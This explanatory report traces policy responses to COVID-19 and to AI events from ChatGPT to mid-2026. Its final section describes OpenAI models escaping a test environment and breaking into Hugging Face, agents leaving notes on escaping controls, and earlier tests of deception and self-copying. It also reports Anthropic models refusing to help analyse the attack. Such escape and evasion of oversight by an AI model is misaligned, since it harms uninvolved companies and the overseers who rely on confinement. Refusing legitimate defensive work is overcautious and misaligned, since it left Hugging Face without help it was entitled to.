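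Negotiators of the WHO pandemic agreement postponed the hardest part, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". The annex would set up a system in which countries quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines and drugs. Participating companies would give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it for it to take effect.

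WHO member states failed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) by May 2026. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) records the decision to keep negotiating, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

### Preparedness spending and the vaccines

The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparing for pandemics would take about $10.5 billion a year more in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which governments created that year to help fill the gap, had raised about $2 billion in total by late 2023. The International Monetary Fund had put the world's economic losses from COVID-19 at about $13,800 billion through 2024. The extra spending would therefore pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of another such pandemic by:

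10.5 ÷ 13,800 ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08 percentage points

Nobody knows exactly how much risk the money would remove, but this is a low bar.

In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan, which Congress never funded. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by 22 per cent as global health funding fell, although CIDRAP reports that its members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20 per cent. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the technology used in two of the most successful COVID-19 vaccines.

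The pandemic did bring some changes. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, far faster than for any earlier vaccine. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccination had prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in its first year, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. Surveillance also improved. The United States began a national programme to test sewage for the virus, and many countries learned to sequence viral genomes routinely. At the WHO's 2026 assembly, Ethiopia's health minister said that the pandemic had led to major investment in laboratories, oxygen supplies and staff, which had helped with later outbreaks.

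These are large achievements, but they mostly help governments respond to outbreaks rather than prevent them. One early exception was China's ban on trading and eating most wild land animals, adopted in February 2020, when officials suspected that the virus had come from a market.

### The disputed origin

The earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild mammals. Researchers later found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in some of the market samples that contained it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and officials cleared the market before testing the species most likely to have carried the virus.

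Wuhan also has a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2018 its scientists joined American colleagues in applying for a grant to insert into such viruses a feature that the COVID-19 virus also has, but the funding agency turned them down. No evidence shows that the centre had the COVID-19 virus or a close enough ancestor, but China has not released records that would help settle the question. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread to people from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident.

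American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and have mostly reached their conclusions with low confidence. The CIA moved to the laboratory explanation in January 2025. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as the truth, with much more certainty than the evidence supports. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* covers a June 2026 accusation by the US intelligence director. In Kamb's *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (2026), published by a campaign group, a retired officer disputes the government's claim that it cannot release more of its records.

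Belief in a laboratory origin spread much faster than the evidence for one. These are the percentages of Americans who accepted it in three polls:

| Poll | Statement | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, March 2020 | The virus was made in a laboratory | 29 | 37 | 21 |
| Politico–Harvard, June 2021 | It leaked from a laboratory | 52 | 59 | 52 |
| Economist–YouGov, February 2023 | It came from a laboratory in China (definitely or probably true) | 66 | 85 | 53 |

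The three questions differ, so the trend is less precise than the table suggests. A natural virus that leaked from a laboratory, for example, would not count as "made" there. Even so, the rise is too large for wording alone to explain, and it happened in both parties. No decisive finding came out between the first two polls, but in May 2021 a group of prominent scientists called for a proper investigation and President Biden ordered an intelligence review. These events may have made it more acceptable to state the belief, as in Kuran and Sunstein's reputational cascades.

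None of these polls measured attitudes to virology. A person could believe the virus came from a laboratory and still want the research to continue under better safety rules.

### American rules on risky research

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or infect new species. Researchers do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines.

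American rules on research that could make pathogens more dangerous began before COVID-19, after incidents that hurt nobody. In 2011, two teams announced that they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and the government introduced a review policy the next year. In 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The government then stopped funding some of this research, known as gain-of-function research, on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In 2017, it replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

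The Biden administration widened these reviews in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. It also notes that the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that the debate over laboratory safety intensified as politicians questioned the origin of COVID-19.

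On 5 May 2025, the day before those rules took effect, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July. In the National Institutes of Health (NIH) statement *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition.

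The policy lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it to resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. It bars federal funding for an experiment that meets two conditions:

- It seeks one of these outcomes, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of doing so.
- It could do serious harm to society, for example to public health or farming.

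If an experiment only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences research for up to five years. The policy also bans funding for research in "countries of concern".

Telling a substantial risk from a potential one is a matter of judgement. The seven outcomes could also cover ordinary work, such as studying how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, if a reviewer thinks the possible harm is serious enough. The ban is less absolute than it sounds, because a footnote says that benefits for developing medicines should be weighed against the harms. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, told *Science* that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky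 Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

Some evidence already supports the worry about breadth. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects were to stay suspended until agencies had issued their guidance and set up the reviews.

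The policy does not cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, and the government acknowledges that a complete ban would need new legislation. The policy also does little to address the risk that a scientist collecting samples will catch a natural virus. NIH has addressed that risk separately. It revived a network that studies emerging diseases but forbade it to look for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers object that the restriction defeats the network's purpose. In August 2026, NIH also proposed extending its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards (NIH, 2026).

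AI Impacts was therefore right to find no significant change in policy by the end of 2023, but that conclusion is now out of date.

### Why prevention fell short

A common explanation for the limited policy response to COVID-19 is that the pandemic's origin is disputed. Investigators could trace radioactive fallout directly to Chernobyl, but a government that dislikes new rules on laboratories can point out that nobody has proved a leak. A pandemic made with AI help would be even harder to trace. However, uncertainty is a poor reason for doing nothing. If someone puts the chance that a laboratory caused the pandemic at only 20 per cent, that still implies 3 million expected deaths from a laboratory leak, out of 15 million in total. The dispute also cannot explain the lack of money for stockpiles and surveillance, which are useful whatever the origin. And the United States tightened its research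 rules while the dispute was unresolved. An administration that regarded the matter as settled issued the strictest version, so officials' beliefs seem to have mattered more than proof.

Partisan division had a clearer effect on public health powers than on research rules. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 American states that had passed laws weakening those powers by September 2021. The laws were a backlash against the authorities who had managed the pandemic, and they left some of them less able to manage the next emergency. On research rules, both parties moved in the same direction. Their differences mainly made the rules unstable rather than preventing them, since one administration replaced the other's policy almost as soon as it began. A future president could also replace the 2026 policy, because it is not a law.

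Many people were also tired of the subject. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who saw the coronavirus as a major threat to public health fell from 67 per cent in July 2020 to 20 per cent in early 2024. This looks like the decline in Downs's attention cycle, but the danger had also fallen, as most people had gained some immunity. Fatigue explains the history of American funding fairly well. In March 2022, weeks after the Omicron wave was killing over 2,000 Americans a day, Congress dropped $15.6 billion of COVID-19 money from a spending bill, though the immediate dispute was over where the money would come from.

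Exhaustion is a less convincing explanation for the treaty's delay. One of the agreement's architects warned against delay in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). But governments have kept sending delegations for five years, and some delegates saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026).

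Rivalry between states, mainly between richer and poorer countries, best explains the treaty's trouble. When a new disease appears in a poor country, that country has samples of the pathogen that rich countries need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. COVID-19 strengthened that grievance because wealthy countries bought most of the early vaccine supply.

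*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the African countries' proposal to keep samples and data under national or regional control and give manufacturers access only after they sign a contract to share the benefits. Some countries reply that manufacturers can obtain genetic sequences anyway. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned in September 2026 that "ideological polarisation" threatened the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). While the first Chernobyl treaty mainly called on governments to share a warning, which requires little sacrifice, the pandemic annex calls on them to share valuable goods during an emergency, when their own voters will want them most.

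### Whether SARS and Ebola had helped

Two smaller outbreaks before COVID-19 served as warnings and led to reforms, but neither produced a new treaty. SARS, caused by a related coronavirus, killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003 before governments contained it. In 2005, WHO members strengthened the International Health Regulations, including the duty to report outbreaks. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. The WHO, which had been slow to declare an emergency, set up a dedicated emergencies programme, and governments and charities founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to develop vaccines in advance.

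Experience of earlier outbreaks seems to have helped some of the places they hit. Taiwan, where SARS had killed dozens, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and recorded fewer than 1,000 COVID-19 deaths in the next two years, although being an island also made its borders easier to control. South Korea had changed its law after a MERS outbreak in 2015 so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and it was testing on a large scale within weeks. But Canada, where SARS had killed 44 people, threw away two million expired masks from its emergency stockpile in 2019 without replacing them.

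Research on earlier coronaviruses helped the response to COVID-19 more than the new reporting rules did. Scientists working on MERS had learned how to stabilise the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, and several COVID-19 vaccines used this method. China had built a national reporting system after SARS, but local officials were slow to use it in December 2019.

SARS had also been a direct warning about laboratories. In the spring of 2004 the virus escaped from a research institute in Beijing, infecting nine people and killing one. Nobody seriously disputed the cause. The head of China's disease control agency resigned, and that November the government issued national rules on laboratory safety.

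## AI events from ChatGPT to Mythos, 2022 to June 2026

Between late 2022 and June 2026, different AI events alarmed different groups. Public concern rose in the months after the release of ChatGPT. The deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots led to lawsuits and state laws in the US. A model called Mythos, which could find and exploit flaws in software, alarmed security officials within days but seems to have had little effect on the wider public.

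### ChatGPT and public concern

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot could write essays and computer code, and anyone with an internet connection could try it. By one estimate it had 100 million users within about two months.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeatedly asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The results below come from Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) for the period up to 2023, and from Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) for the next one. The awareness figures come from Pew's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026).

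| Percentage of Americans | 2021 | December 2022 | August 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 50 |
| Had heard "a lot" about AI | – | 26 | 33 | 47 |

The 2023 survey covered 11,201 people, so sampling error cannot explain a rise of 14 points. An existing trend probably doesn't explain it either, because concern had barely changed between 2021 and the December 2022 survey. That survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the rise came over the next eight months. During that time, Microsoft's new chatbot threatened some users, OpenAI released a stronger model, prominent scientists warned of human extinction, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Pew's figures cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of these later events.

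Greater awareness can explain only part of the rise in concern. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI grew by 7 points between the two surveys, which would account for only half of the rise even if all of those people had become concerned as a result. Awareness then rose by another 14 points by 2025 while concern stayed level. Concern was also similar across parties in June 2025, when 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

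Swiss opinion moved in the same direction. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both groups considered seven decisions an AI might make: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a medical treatment and releasing a prisoner. Across all seven, the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 per cent, and the share wanting a human to decide without any AI rose from 18 to 26 per cent.

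Most of these decisions have little to do with chatbots, and the questionnaire told people to think of systems already in use, such as voice assistants and facial recognition. Distrust of generative AI may therefore have spread to other kinds of AI. Baumann and colleagues raise another possibility, that people changed their idea of what "AI" means. Someone who pictured shopping recommendations in 2022 may by 2023 have pictured a fluent chatbot that invents facts.

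News coverage probably contributed too. AI's share of Swiss news roughly tripled over the period. By the second survey, 96 per cent of respondents had heard of ChatGPT but only 45 per cent had tried it, so many were judging it from what others said. Women's acceptance of AI fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans. The study cannot establish what caused these changes, and without a survey from before 2022 it cannot rule out that the decline had already begun.

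### From open letters to binding rules

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This statement called for no specific action, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

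The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021. Its rules depended on a system's use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and it had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Member governments had begun to discuss adding such rules before ChatGPT appeared, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for much stricter ones. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, but the final agreement in December kept binding obligations.

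The Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, summarise the training data and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

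ChatGPT probably made this part of the AI Act much stronger but did not cause the Act, just as the thalidomide scandal strengthened a drug bill that Senator Kefauver had already written. China acted faster. Its rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, although they were meant to control political content as well as improve safety.

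Other governments preferred voluntary measures. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no binding rules. Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute to test models that companies agree to submit.

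President Biden went further just before the summit with *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order relied on a Cold War law about industrial production instead of a new act of Congress, so the next president could cancel it without Congress. President Trump did so on his first day back in office in January 2025. Weeks later, Vice President Vance argued at an international summit that building AI mattered more than "hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

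Americans were about as concerned about AI in June 2025 as in August 2023, so this reversal did not follow a change in public opinion. Axios slightly exaggerates when it writes that the Trump administration dismantled every meaningful safety effort of the Biden years. The American safety institute dropped "safety" from its name but survived inside the Commerce Department, which announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Downs observed in 1972 that agencies founded during a burst of public interest tend to survive after that interest fades.

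### Deaths linked to chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it at length with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that ChatGPT kept talking to him. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

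It is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a particular death. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company had about 800 million weekly users, so this amounts to:

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, roughly 72,000 of those 800 million users would die by suicide every year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. ChatGPT might also prevent some deaths. The number of users who die by suicide is therefore poor evidence against the company, and the lawsuits rely on what the chatbots wrote to particular people.

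This is one reason identifiable victims were so important. A court needs a plaintiff whom the defendant may have injured, and a family with saved conversations can provide both the plaintiff and the evidence. Psychologists also suggest that people feel more for one named victim than for a statistic. In an experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, published in 2007, people gave an average of $2.38 to help a named girl but $1.14 when they read only figures about millions of hungry people. A replication published in 2023 found no such difference, so the legal explanation is better supported.

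The victims' ages also affected the legislative response. A Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide in 2023 after weeks of talking to a chatbot. His widow's anonymous account made headlines around the world but led to no comparable legislation. It was hard to argue that a 14-year-old had knowingly accepted the risk, and American legislators were already used to regulating what technology companies may offer to children.

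Adam Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. That month the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. Even opponents of AI regulation made an exception for child safety. When President Trump ordered officials in December 2025 to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, he told them to exempt state child-safety rules.

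New York had acted first, passing a law in May 2025 that requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's law, which Garcia supported, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to publish their procedures for handling suicidal messages. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also take steps to keep sexual images from them and remind them every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Washington and Oregon passed their own chatbot laws in 2026.

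The California bill was already before the legislature when Adam Raine died, so his case did not prompt it, though it probably made the bill harder to oppose. Despite the publicity, legislators weakened the bill before the final vote, and some child-safety groups withdrew their support. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill but vetoed a stricter one the same day, because he feared that the stricter bill would keep minors from using chatbots altogether.

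Companies changed their products before most of these laws took effect. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 that November. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired the startup's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury had decided whether the chatbot was to blame for Sewell Setzer's death.

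### Why Mythos alarmed security officials

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn ordinary access to a machine into complete control.

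Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Outside tests were important because a company that calls its own product too dangerous to release is also advertising it. Britain's safety institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had been measuring the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could solve any exercise at that level.

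The AI Security Institute had also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours in total. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. On average it finished 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

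On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett publicly confirmed the summons.

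Officials had good reason to react before anyone was hurt. Much of the world's software had been safe only because few people had the skill to find serious unknown flaws in it. Banks and hospitals also take time to install security updates. If other developers could soon build a model like Mythos, attackers might find flaws faster than organisations could fix them. The announcement therefore had a high signal value for people who understood computer security, many of whom were responsible for the systems at risk.

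The public had much less to react to. Anyone could try ChatGPT, but GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) noted that even the main US cybersecurity agency had not been able to use Mythos. There was also no victim and no visible damage, such as a blackout or an emptied bank account. Two weeks after the announcement, half of Americans did not know who Anthropic's chief executive was, according to Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), though people can worry about a technology without knowing who runs the company. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in late June, up 2 points from a year earlier, but the change could easily be due to chance.

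### The June order and the export controls

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a plan for AI legislation that would leave companies largely unregulated. By early May, it was considering government review of new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos and reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120 companies.

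Mythos was probably the main cause, but not the only one. Before Mythos came out, officials had been working on a framework for testing AI used by government, according to one source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). GZERO Media also points to voters' growing worries about jobs and the effect of data centres on energy bills.

President Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on 21 May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he postponed it after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. Under that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier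 models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security, an online legal journal, argues that the order could not lawfully have imposed licensing anyway, because it cited no law that would allow this.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

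Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received no detailed reasons. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It objected that this had revealed only minor flaws, which other companies' models could also find. If that is correct, the ban did little for security. But the government did not publish its order or its evidence, so outsiders have mainly the company's account.

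Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies a 2018 law on exports with possible military uses as the directive's likely legal basis. The Commerce Department had often used private letters under that law to restrict sales of computer chips to China, but never so broadly. The article also mentions speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. The ban may therefore have resulted partly from that dispute, and not only from concern about AI hacking.

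The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed, under government pressure, to initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying this should not become "the long-term default".

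Critics said the government had created a licensing system without published rules. In early August, officials reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for, but they did not release it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. Developers had learned that the government could take a model off the market overnight, which gave them a strong reason to take part.

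### Which audiences responded, and with what rules

| Event | Audience that responded most clearly | Binding result by the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The public, AI researchers and national governments | Rules in the EU and China; a US reporting rule that lasted 15 months |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | Parents, courts and state legislators | State laws on companion chatbots, mainly to protect minors and people at risk of suicide |
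| Mythos | Security and finance officials | An order to one company, lifted after 18 days |

Public concern did not determine whether rules followed. Nearly all of the rise in concern came in the first eight months of 2023, yet the United States dropped its main federal AI safety rule in 2025. Mythos led to a change of policy within two months without any clear change in public opinion. Security officials could act quickly because they did not need to persuade voters or Congress, but for the same reason their measures were easy to withdraw. In Europe and the United States, the rules that lasted came from legislatures, and both the EU and California had bills under way before the events that helped to strengthen or pass them. China's lasting rules came from government agencies, which did not need a legislature's approval.

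## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack the company. The direct harm was small, but safety researchers had been predicting this kind of event for years. Some security experts thought only a real incident, a "Three Mile Island for AI", would make governments act. Pollsters questioned Americans about AI throughout 2026, so it should be possible to see whether the breach changed opinion, although most of their results are hard to compare.

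### Twelve days from attack to admission

The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to a timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Reuters, quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, dates the models' escape to 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the models were its own. Its staff reportedly first saw signs of the escape on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face's announcement.

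The models were looking for answers to the test they were taking. They got into four accounts on four online services, although OpenAI found nothing elsewhere as serious as the intrusion at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and most of the roughly 17,600 actions the models took achieved nothing. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate noticed that the agent had simulated destructive commands instead of carrying them out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced the affected credentials, reported the incident to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords.

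The breach had much more signal value than this harm suggests. Researchers had already seen models deceive their developers or try to copy themselves in controlled tests. This time the models affected a company that had no part in the test, and OpenAI failed to notice for days, so the breach was evidence about its monitoring as well as its models.

The breach also exposed a gap in the government measures that followed the alarm over Mythos. They mostly concerned models that companies were about to release. One of the models involved in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, became widely available on 9 July, the day the attack began, after talks with the government about its safeguards. Another was an internal prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release. Peter Wallich, a policy expert who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, called existing regulation "fundamentally limited" because most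 of it does not cover what companies do with models internally.

### Warning shot or marketing stunt?

Wallich also called the breach "a clear warning shot" in an interview for *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said it should be a wake-up call about losing control of AI, since no human had directed or intended the attack and it had done real harm. Apollo tests models for AI companies and so benefits from demand for testing, but the facts Hobbhahn cited are not in serious dispute, and they seem sufficient to make the breach a warning shot.

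Alarm grew as the news passed from one group to another, much as Kasperson and colleagues would predict. In its notice, Hugging Face claimed that an AI agent had run the whole attack and gave routine advice about access tokens. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". Headlines such as Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* then made "rogue" the standard description. According to Platformer, the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra later wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

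Not all of this growth was distortion, since new evidence can justify more alarm. Between the first notice and Cotra's judgement, people learned that the attacker was a leading AI company's own system. Reuters also reported that an agent had left notes that appeared to be instructions for future versions on how to escape OpenAI's controls, though it could not establish a link between the notes and the breach.

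Other people played the breach down, and Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes several of them. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, thought both companies came out of it looking too good. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher in Bavaria, objected to the word "rogue" because it let OpenAI blame the model for the company's own failure.

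These critics accepted that the breach had happened. Hutchins, if anything, found it more alarming than the headlines suggested, and said the real story was that OpenAI had been reckless in how it confined and monitored its models. The critics' complaint, which can be true even of a real warning shot, was that OpenAI had turned a safety failure into an advertisement for its models' abilities.

Some social media users went further and dismissed the whole story as a sales pitch. Platformer, whose columnist discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee, replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up with law enforcement involved. The reply is convincing, because a company that wanted publicity could have found a safer way to get it than an intrusion into another firm's computers. But the suspicion was understandable. AI companies had often promoted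 their products by describing how dangerous they were, which made it easy to discount even the industry's accurate warnings.

Platformer's critics also argued that a statistical system has no intentions, so it is a mistake to talk of a model "wanting" to escape, and that the model had merely imitated hacker stories in its training data. Neither argument, even if correct, makes another breach less likely. Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, told Scientific American that the model was not malicious and "was just doing what it was optimized to do". Anyone worried about future models would see that as the problem, because developers will go on optimising more capable systems for goals they have not fully specified.

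As after Fukushima, what people blame affects whether they expect the problem to recur. People who blame weak security at one laboratory can expect better security to solve it, but those who blame how developers train models will expect it to return elsewhere. The evidence supports both explanations. The system confining the models had a flaw, and the models worked hard to find it, although OpenAI had designed the test to measure their hacking skills and they had been told to act like attackers.

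The breach also set off an argument about open models, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack, but they refused much of the work because analysing an attack looks like preparing one. It then used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had required American companies to restrict their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release, so a precaution against misuse hindered Hugging Face's response to the breach.

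Within a week of OpenAI's admission, the chip maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open tools for cyber defence. Platformer regards the alliance mainly as a lobbying effort. Its members resemble Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. Robert Trager of Oxford instead expected governments to restrict open models, and thought they would then have to provide some of the defence themselves. The breach made the risk more vivid, but people could cite it in support of either more restrictions or fewer.

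### Polls before and after the breach

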